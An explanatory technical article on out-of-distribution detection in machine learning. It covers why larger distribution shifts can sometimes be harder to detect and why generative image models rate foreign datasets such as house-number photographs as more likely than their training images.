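# When larger departures from training data are harder to detect than small ones

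## What does it mean for a larger departure to be harder to detect?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution. For a skin-lesion classifier trained on clean photographs, other clean photographs of lesions are in-distribution, while X-rays, holiday snapshots and lesion photographs with a surgeon's ink marks are all OOD. The classifier will return a diagnosis for all of these inputs. A detector runs beside or inside the classifier and flags inputs for which the diagnosis should not be trusted.

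Shift is the difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model encounters in use. Most people who work on detection expect a large shift to be easier to notice than a small one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, states the usual rule that samples far from the training set are very easy to detect because they are very different from it. Benchmark results are mostly consistent with this. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection methods, found that performance was generally lowest on the out-of-distribution data that most resembled the training data.

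The expectation that larger departures are easier to detect has exceptions. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors still have trouble with the most extreme shifts, which many assume are the easiest to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) write that much previous work assumes a monotonic relationship between similarity and detectability, and they report cases that break it. Describing such cases precisely requires definitions of "detection" and "larger", and "larger" is harder to define.

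### Scores, thresholds and flags

A typical detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input if the score is at or above a threshold. The score might be the classifier's uncertainty, or the distance between the input's features (the numbers a neural network uses internally to represent it) and the features of training examples. It might also come from a generative model, which assigns each input a likelihood (a probability density); a low likelihood then gives a high anomaly score. Valdenegro-Toro warns that some methods use the opposite sign, with low scores for strange inputs. Designers often have only in-distribution data when they set the threshold.

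Two metrics summarise how well anomaly scores separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every OOD input scores lower than every in-distribution one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. These errors are called false positives because *OODD* (2025) and most of the field treat "in-distribution" as the positive class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, reports both metrics because AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR95 describes a single one.

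Suppose three in-distribution inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 3. Three inputs from a near shift, meaning foreign data that closely resemble the training data, have scores of 2.5, 3.5 and 4. Pairing each foreign input with each in-distribution input gives nine pairs, and the foreign input has the higher score in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9. Three inputs from a far shift, meaning data that hardly resemble the training data, have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5. The foreign input now has the higher score in only one pair, 1.5 against 1, so AUROC is 1/9.

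An AUROC of 1/9 is still informative. Flipping the sign, so that the detector flags low scores, raises the far shift to 8/9 but lowers the near shift to 1/9. Flagging scores far from 2 in either direction gives 7/9 on both shifts. The table adds a further shift whose scores, 1.9, 2 and 2.1, fall in the middle of the normal range. Because there are only three in-distribution inputs, the FPR95 threshold has to accept all of them.

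| What the detector flags | Near: AUROC, FPR95 | Far: AUROC, FPR95 | Middle: AUROC, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 8/9, 1/3 | 1/9, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| Low scores | 1/9, 1 | 8/9, 1/3 | 1/2, 1 |
| Scores far from 2 | 7/9, 1/3 | 7/9, 1/3 | 5/18, 1 |

The two-sided rule is a different detector rather than a repair of the original, and it also needs the centre of the normal scores. It performs slightly worse than the original on the near shift and worse than guessing on the middle shift. Choosing sensibly between these rules requires some idea of which shift to expect.

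### Inversion, merging and missing inputs

The far shift above shows score inversion, where the detector scores the foreign inputs as more normal than the familiar ones and AUROC falls below 0.5. The middle shift under the one-sided rules shows merging, where the scores of the shifted inputs fall among those of the familiar ones and AUROC is 0.5. With merging, changing the score's sign or threshold will not help much.

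*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for every score, some shifts leave the distribution of scores the same as on training data, even if the designer knows the training distribution exactly. A score reduces an input with perhaps thousands of dimensions to one number. Unless that number determines the whole input, other distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores and differ only in what the number leaves out. Suppose a detector scores each roll of a die by its probability under a fair die. Every roll scores 1/6, including every roll of a loaded die that always lands on four. The detector therefore cannot tell the two dice apart, although anyone watching for fours soon could.

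A detector also misses inputs that never reach it. Anthony and colleagues studied skin photographs with ink marks that do not show up in the medical metadata. If a clinic saves computing time by running its detector only on images with unusual metadata, an ink-marked photograph with ordinary metadata gets no score. AUROC does not count these misses, because it averages only over inputs that got a score.

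A reversal means that detection gets worse as the shift grows. Showing one takes at least two shifts of different sizes, so none of these failures is enough by itself. For example, Zhang and colleagues recount that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) do worse than chance at detecting SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by likelihood. This result is an inversion, but it doesn't show how detection changes with distance. If a dataset closer to CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.2 and SVHN had 0.4, both would be inverted, yet detection would improve with distance. A reversal can also occur without an inversion, as when AUROC falls from 0.95 on a small shift to 0.80 on a large one.

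Both patterns appear in an experiment by Anthony and colleagues, who trained classifiers on photographs of pills and of metal nuts, then tested detectors on images of items with ink on them. The ink was either similar or dissimilar in colour to the region the classifier relies on. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by how far its features lie from those of training images, had an AUROC of 0.93 on pills with similar ink and 0.86 on pills with dissimilar ink. On the nuts, it fell from 0.71 to 0.37. Both products therefore show a reversal when departure is measured by colour distance, but only the nuts show an inversion. The test sets are tiny (18 inked pill images and 16 inked nut images), but accuracy dropped in the same direction for most of the 40 methods in the study across seven benchmarks.

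### Larger by which measure?

In the same study, larger colour charts were easier to detect, as usual. Charts that covered more than a tenth of a skin photograph were easy to detect in every colour, so Anthony and colleagues left them out. But charts in more foreign colours were harder to detect, so whether these photographs show a reversal depends on whether one measures difference by size or by colour.

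Benchmark builders mostly use human judgement of meaning to decide how large a departure is. According to *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), a far shift usually has different classes and a different style, such as handwritten digits against colour photographs, and a near shift is similar in both. The paper adds "adjacent" shifts, which have the greatest possible overlap with the training data, such as the same face with another expression. At the other end, *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image collection whose tasks include sorting wheat, adds "extreme" shifts, using general photographs unrelated to its own subject.

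Sources disagree about which datasets count as "near" or "far" from the training data. For models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, *OODD* follows the OpenOOD benchmark and counts the nature photographs of iNaturalist as far. A table in Valdenegro-Toro's notes lists the same pair as near. The labels may also be circular. An illustration in *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the label "Far/Easy-OOD", and if "far" means "easy", then larger departures cannot be harder to detect, by definition. A benchmark label is therefore evidence about such reversals only if someone assigned it without looking at the detection results. Anthony and colleagues similarly note that a fixed boundary between familiar and foreign data would presuppose a perfect detector.

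Datasets also differ in more than meaning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats semantic shift (new classes) and covariate shift (the same classes with a new appearance) as separate axes. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, a photograph of a wolf is a larger departure in meaning than a pencil drawing of a dog, but the drawing probably differs far more from the training data in its pixels.

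Ranking departures by their distance in feature space gives yet another order, which depends on the distance measure. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, divides each difference by how much the training data vary in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the training data and another has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 10 in the first counts as 1 and a shift of 3 in the second counts as 3, so the smaller shift is the larger distance. Anthony and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their colour effect. In their skin-lesion models, the feature directions that responded most to ink colour tended to be those in which the training data already varied a lot (a rank correlation of 0.47).

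Statisticians compare whole distributions instead. Write $p$ for the training density and $q$ for the foreign one. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over foreign inputs. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and infinite if the foreign source can produce something that the training source never could. Total variation, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

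$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

These measures can rank the same two shifts in opposite orders. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In shift A, every reading goes up by 2. In shift B, one reading in a hundred jams at exactly 1,000 and the rest stay normal. Shift A moves the average by 2 and has a KL divergence of 2, while shift B moves the average by 10 and has infinite KL divergence, so B is larger by both measures. But the total variation is 0.68 for A and only 0.01 for B, because 99 of every 100 readings under B are unaffected. An inequality used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) implies that KL divergence must go to infinity as total variation approaches 1, but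 KL divergence can also be infinite when total variation is small, as in shift B.

The cleanest tests avoid much of this by changing one thing at a time. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark of medical records, multiplies a feature by increasingly large factors, gradually turning a near shift into a far one. There is little doubt about which shift in such a series is larger.

### What a fully informed detector can do

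Of all these measures, total variation has the closest tie to detection. Imagine a designer who knows both distributions, with a fair coin deciding which of them produces each input. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* give the lowest error rate that any detector can reach in this setting, a result known as Le Cam's lemma:

$$\text{lowest error}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\bigr)$$

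To prove this, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector accepts as normal. The detector errs when a training-source input falls outside $A$ or a foreign input falls inside, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}[1-P(A)+Q(A)]$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}[1-(P(A)-Q(A))]$. The best choice of $A$ maximizes $P(A)-Q(A)$, and that maximum is the total variation. The best detector accepts an input when $p(x)$ is at least $q(x)$, so it thresholds the likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ at 1. For the fair and the loaded die, total variation is 5/6 and the lowest error is 1/12. The detector flags every four and is wrong only when the fair die rolls a four.

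For a fully informed detector, a larger total variation distance from the training data always lowers the minimum achievable error. If a departure that is larger by this measure is harder to detect, the difficulty must come from the detector's limitations rather than from the detection problem itself.

It can easily come from not knowing $q$. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a simple case. The training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this density perfectly. The foreign data have the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation ε, so they bunch up around zero, where the training density is highest. On average their log-likelihood is higher than that of the training data, by $(1-\varepsilon^2)/2$. Working out the example for three values of ε shows what happens to a detector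 that flags low likelihood:

| ε | Total variation | Lowest achievable error | AUROC when flagging low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

In each successive row of the table, the two distributions differ more, the informed detector gets better, and the likelihood detector gets worse. This is a true reversal, and it occurs even with a perfect model of the training data. For ε = 0.1, the informed rule is to flag any value within about 0.22 of zero, which nobody would think to do without knowing what the foreign data look like. If the foreign data were wider than the training data, the right rule would be to flag values far from zero. As Zhang and Wischik note, the likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, but in practice $q$ is hard to obtain.

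A network's features can lose the difference between training data and foreign data before a detector computes any score. Computation on the inputs can reduce the total variation between two distributions but can never increase it, a result known as the data-processing inequality (Han, 2021, *Lecture 3*). If a network maps house numbers and animals to the same features, the total variation in features is zero, and no detector that reads only those features can do better than guessing. A designer who knew the foreign data in advance could choose features that preserve the difference, so this failure too comes from not knowing what the foreign data will be.

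The designer doesn't need to know $q$ if the two sources have no possible inputs in common. The true training density is then zero on every foreign input, so flagging low density works perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They think real dataset pairs are like this, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 however long they sampled. On that view, detection fails because of errors in the model's estimate of $p$, and the practical issue is what a detector can learn from a finite number of training examples.

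### Far shifts with a guaranteed gap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out when OOD detection can be learned. Detection may be unlearnable even when the supports of the two distributions, roughly the regions where they can produce inputs, don't touch. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many training distributions, and foreign inputs may lie in any gap between the examples. If a share α of the inputs is foreign, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs of distributions, which is one error in four when half the inputs are foreign.

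If the supports lie more than some known distance τ apart, however, the detector can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball, and flag the rest. No foreign input can lie inside a ball, so the detector flags every foreign input. Its only errors are false alarms on in-distribution inputs that no ball covers, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

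Garov and Chaudhuri show that a gap of τ alone does not guarantee that any fixed number of examples is enough for every training distribution, because an unbounded support can always need more balls. If the support also fits within a known diameter, a fixed number is enough, but it may be enormous. The number of balls needed to fill a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image has one dimension for every pixel value.

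A detector that flags every input more than τ from all its examples cannot catch a smaller departure and miss a larger one, as measured by its own distance. But this guarantee holds only for a distance in which foreign inputs are at least τ from familiar ones. Detectors that measure distance in a network's features, where there are fewer dimensions to cover, need the network to keep the two that far apart in those features, which ordinary classifier training does nothing to enforce.

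## Why do generative models rate foreign images as more likely than their training images?

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind reported that such models often assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to their training images. We would expect the opposite, because a probability density must integrate to one, so a model that raises it on the training images must lower it elsewhere. The finding is a problem for detecting foreign images by their low likelihood, a method that requires no foreign examples and no choice of distance.

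### How an image gets its likelihood

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. Densities over so many dimensions are extremely large or extremely small, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, where $D$ is the number of dimensions:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Bits per dimension is a unit from data compression, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) explains that a program given the right probabilities can compress an image to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Each dimension is one colour value, which takes 8 bits uncompressed, so a model that assigns an image 3 bits per dimension could compress it to about three eighths of its raw size.

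A normalizing flow is a generative model that computes this density exactly. It is an invertible neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length. Training pushes the $z$ values of the training images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard normal (independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

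$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $f(x)=10x$ in one dimension, values of $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1 spread over the interval from −1 to 1. The same probability occupies a tenth of the length in $x$, so the density at $x$ is ten times the density at $z$. Training rewards strong stretching, but it also pushes $z$ away from the centre of the bell curve, where the first term is largest.

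### House numbers score higher than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, the photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood it assigned to images from SVHN, the house numbers. They trained another Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also tested images of a single colour and images of random pixels.

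| Test images | Bits per dimension, trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension, trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One flat colour | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Over 3,072 dimensions, the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap isn't due to a few odd images. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC on this pair of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

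The inversion occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as detection requires. For this reversed pair, Kamkari and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.987 with the flow and 0.996 with the diffusion model.

Nalisnick and colleagues also saw these inversions in two models that aren't flows. One was a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones and multiplies the probabilities. The other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code, decodes it and gives only an approximate likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

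A Glow model trained on ImageNet assigned modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs than to ImageNet itself, and drastically higher likelihoods to SVHN. SVHN's house numbers surely differ more in meaning from ImageNet than photographs of animals and vehicles do, so on that measure the larger departure is harder to detect. Greying is a cleaner case because it changes only one property. Moving every pixel value towards mid-grey takes a photograph further from the original, but it raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. This process ends at a flat grey image, which scored 0.589 bits per dimension. Random pixels are also nothing like CIFAR-10, but a likelihood threshold would catch them easily.

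### A perfect model can do the same

In Zhang and Wischik's bell-curve example, a perfect model gave higher likelihoods to foreign data with a smaller spread. The effect is far stronger in 3,072 dimensions. If the training images follow a standard normal distribution there, the log-likelihood of an image under a perfect model depends only on its distance from the origin:

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

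Suppose the foreign images also have mean zero, but a standard deviation of $s$ in every dimension. Each dimension adds the same gap in mean log-likelihood as in the one-dimensional example, so when $s$ is below 1, the foreign images have a higher mean log-likelihood by $D(1-s^2)/2$. Their KL divergence from the training distribution is $\tfrac{D}{2}(s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. The table gives both quantities in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Its last column is for foreign images that have the same standard deviation as the training images but a different mean, chosen to give the same KL divergence.

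| $s$ | KL divergence | Mean log-likelihood above training images | AUROC, smaller spread | AUROC, shifted mean, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 292 | below 0.000001 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 977 | 1,152 | below 0.000001 | 1.00 |

The log-likelihoods of the training images have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. If the foreign images have only a tenth less spread than the training images, their average log-likelihood is therefore more than seven standard deviations above the training average. When the mean moves instead, the average log-likelihood falls by exactly the KL divergence, so detection improves with distance. Even with a perfect model, then, a larger shift can make likelihood a better or worse detector, depending on the shift's direction.

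A region can have high density but almost no samples because density is probability per unit of volume. Nearly all the training images in this example lie in a thin shell about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the origin. The density peaks at the origin, but so little volume lies near it that samples almost never fall there. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses the origin as the test input, which has the highest possible likelihood but is nothing like a sample.

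The shell is an example of what information theory calls a typical set. This set contains the inputs for which $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average value, the entropy $H(p)$. For a single input and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, the condition is

$$\bigl|-\log p(x)-H(p)\bigr|\le\epsilon$$

In the Gaussian example, the typicality condition becomes $\tfrac12\bigl|D-\lVert x\rVert^2\bigr|\le\epsilon$, which for $\epsilon=0$ holds only on the shell, as *SCOPED* (2025) notes. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that image models are similar and built a test on the idea. SVHN would then lie in a region of high density outside the typical set of the CIFAR-10 model, which would explain why that model never generates house numbers. They illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on the flat grey image,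 which is the most likely image even though no sample from the Gaussian resembles it.

Typical sets do not explain which foreign images land in the high-density region. They are also hard to define usefully for single inputs when the components of the data are not independent, according to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The review article *Machine Learning* (2025) partly explains which images do, tracing the problem to foreign inputs that lie close to the peak of the density in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 3,071 have a standard deviation of 0.1. An input that lies 30 units from the mean in the wide direction loses 4.5 nats of log-likelihood. If it is exactly at the mean in all the narrow directions, it gains about 1,535 nats over a typical training input. An image can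 therefore differ greatly from the training data in the directions that matter to people and still have a very high likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation in 2018 was also about variance. They wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean pixel values and a smaller variance. To see what follows from this, they approximated the log-likelihood by its slope and curvature around the shared mean $x_0$. With equal means the slope drops out, leaving

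$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\bigr\}$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $\Sigma$ the covariance of each. If the log-density curves downwards, a smaller variance gives a higher likelihood. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the formula predicts that SVHN will come out ahead whatever the parameter values. When they trained such a model, SVHN did come out ahead. The formula also gives the right order for the ImageNet model, since SVHN has the smallest variance of those datasets and ImageNet the largest.

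Differences in pixel variance are too crude to explain the results for ordinary flows, though. The peak log-density of a Gaussian is only $D/2$ nats above the average for its own samples, which is 0.72 bits per dimension. No Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 could therefore favour SVHN by the observed 1.07 bits. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, also removed SVHN's advantage while hardly changing its variance. They added faint noise to the SVHN images, which raised the pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The noisy house numbers then scored below CIFAR-10. (These variances imply noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6% of the pixel range, although the noise level printed in the paper is larger.)

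### Simple data have low entropy

A more general explanation covers the noise as well. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into two parts. Write $M$ for the model and $m$ for its density. For foreign data with density $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{m}\right]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$$

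The same holds for the training distribution $P$. Subtracting the two gives the average margin by which training data score above foreign data:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log m]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m]=\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)-\mathrm{KL}(P,M)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

A detector needs this margin to be positive. The margin increases with the KL divergence of the foreign data from the model and shrinks when the foreign data have low entropy. With a perfect model, $\mathrm{KL}(P,M)$ is zero, and the foreign data score higher on average whenever $H(P)-H(Q)$ is greater than $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$. In the Gaussian example with $s=0.5$, the foreign images have 2,129 nats less entropy than the training images, and their KL divergence is 977 nats, so they score 1,152 nats higher on average.

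The formula also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If a model trains on the narrow data and the wide data are foreign, the entropy difference of 2,129 nats changes sign and adds to a KL divergence of 2,479, so the foreign images score 4,608 nats lower. CIFAR-10 photographs are busier than house numbers, and clothing is busier than digits, so it makes sense that the failure appears only when the model trains on the busier set. The formula also fits the results for noise. Most pixels in a smooth image are almost determined by the others, and even faint noise makes them much less predictable, which raises the entropy a lot.

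Foreign inputs can score higher on average even if the two sets of scores overlap heavily. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when the overlap must be small. If foreign inputs score higher by $\mu$ on average, and the difference in score between a random foreign input and a random training input has variance $\sigma^2$, then the foreign input scores higher in at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$ of all pairs. For the Gaussian example at $s=0.9$, this lower bound is 97%, and the true share is almost 100%.

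The decomposition always holds, but it explains the image results only if the KL term is small enough. That is doubtful for a perfect model. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no possible images in common, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath believe, the KL divergence is infinite and the average log-likelihood of SVHN is minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point and conclude that errors in the model may be part of the cause. They did not measure how much each term contributes, because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions.

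Density also depends on how the data are represented, as *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out. If a number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If we record its square instead, the density at $y$ becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, so 0.1, recorded as 0.01, has nine times the density of 0.9, recorded as 0.81. The underlying data are the same, and a perfect model of either version would be correct. Any explanation in terms of density or entropy therefore depends on the representation, which for these models is raw pixel values.

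### Thin regions with high density and little probability

Kamkari and colleagues assume that familiar and foreign images do not overlap, and explain the high likelihoods by the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. A circle drawn on two-dimensional paper is one-dimensional, because one number is enough to say where on the circle a point lies. Similarly, images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the dimension of the surface there, and it is lower for simple images.

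Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussian clouds far apart. The familiar cloud has a share $1-\delta$ of the probability, and is wide (standard deviation $\sigma$) in two directions and very thin (standard deviation $\varepsilon$) in the third. The foreign cloud has the tiny remaining share $\delta$ and is wide in only one direction. The first is close to a flat sheet and the second to a line. Dividing the density at the centre of the foreign cloud by the density at the centre of the familiar one gives

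$$\frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\delta\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

The foreign centre therefore has the higher density whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, it has ten times the density, even though only about one in a thousand samples from the model would come from the foreign cloud.

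With images the difference in dimension can be much larger than one, and each missing dimension multiplies the ratio by another $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If the foreign surface had ten fewer dimensions, the same $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ would give it ten times the density even with $\delta=10^{-39}$, which is too small for anyone ever to see a sample from it. This explains how a flow can have high density on house numbers and never produce one. It also explains the direction of the effect, because if the foreign images had more dimensions than the familiar ones, a high density would give them a lot of probability and the model would generate them.

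To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension of images under their trained flows. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing images but lower estimated dimensions. Likelihood and dimension together separated the two datasets clearly, although the datasets overlapped on each measure alone. For diffusion models, their dimension estimates differ greatly from those of established methods, so the diffusion results depend on the estimates ranking images correctly rather than on their values.

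They disagree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who blame a poor fit to the training data, because a model's own samples usually score lower than the foreign images too. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so the inversion can occur without a poor fit to the data being compared. The entropy formula also applies here, because a flow has some density everywhere and the KL divergence need not be infinite. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that, among flows of various sizes trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, how well a flow modelled the faces was not strongly associated with how well it detected CIFAR-10. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, though, because a thin spike of density on house numbers is itself an error if CIFAR-10 can never contain a house number, even if the spike barely affects the model's fit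 or its samples.

Training does little to prevent such spikes in density. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that has the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of foreign images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in small balls around the training images, which together hold at most half of the probability, and moves the rest into tiny balls around the foreign images. Both densities get the same score in training, so the training objective can't determine where a spike goes. Spikes would be unlikely to fall on real datasets such as SVHN by chance.

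### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

The training objective doesn't determine how likely a model rates foreign images, so that depends on the network's design. Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows built from coupling layers, such as Glow. Each coupling layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift and a scale for the rest. In the most common arrangement, the two parts alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A larger scale increases the volume term, which raises the likelihood, but it also magnifies whatever remains after the shift and pushes $z$ away from the centre of the bell curve, which lowers the likelihood. A large scale therefore helps only if the shift cancels the other pixels almost completely. This means an image gets a high likelihood when the network can accurately predict those pixels from the unchanged ones.

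Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a model that learns to predict pixels from their neighbours can also do so on unfamiliar images. A flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Its scales were largest in backgrounds and patches of uniform colour, and house numbers have more such patches than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Later layers reconstructed the hidden half of an image almost perfectly, even for digits, although hiding the whole top or bottom half at a time should have made local prediction impossible. The first layer predicted poorly, but it encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the networks inside the layers so that they could pass on less information, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits lower likelihoods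 than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images, so this mechanism is only part of the cause.

The number of dimensions alone can't be the cause either. One image classifier has 1,792 internal features, more than half the number of pixel values in each image, yet flows trained on its features for SVHN or CelebA detected the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features did less well, with an AUROC of 0.73 against SVHN.

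Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the importance of neighbouring pixels more directly. They built a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel using only earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away, and compared it with a full PixelCNN that uses all the earlier pixels. They trained both models on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
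| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model can't represent a whole horse or truck, and its samples have no recognisable content, yet it gives the house numbers in SVHN the same average likelihood as the full model does. On CIFAR-10, the larger structure that the full model has learned improves likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension, while SVHN's advantage from local predictability alone is 1.12. Knowledge of the training data does favour the training images, but by much too little to offset that advantage. Foreign images don't always score higher, since CelebA faces scored below CIFAR-10 in both models.

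Models also tend to rate simpler images as more likely within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models and compared the rankings with how much each image shrinks when saved as a JPEG file, since simpler images shrink more. The rank correlation was 0.90 for a version of PixelCNN, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel with the same kind of network as a language model.

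Lu and colleagues then retrained some of the models on only the most complex tenth of the training images, as ranked by likelihood. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.80 or more. When they trained on a single complex image, the correlation was still at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN, which ranked images more by how closely their colours and textures resembled that image. The effect therefore doesn't depend on simple training images, at least in two of the three models. Before any training, the rankings from iGPT and PixelCNN showed no such pattern, while Glow's already had a correlation of 0.48. The preference seems to come from training on almost any picture and, in Glow, partly from the architecture. Lu and colleagues consider the deeper reason an open problem.

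The local-pixel account is most complete for flows with coupling layers and for PixelCNNs. Kamkari and colleagues found no conclusive explanation of why diffusion models assign high densities to other real datasets. The low likelihood these models assign to their own generated samples is also unexplained. It occurs even after training on MNIST, when the models don't rate foreign images as more likely than their training images.

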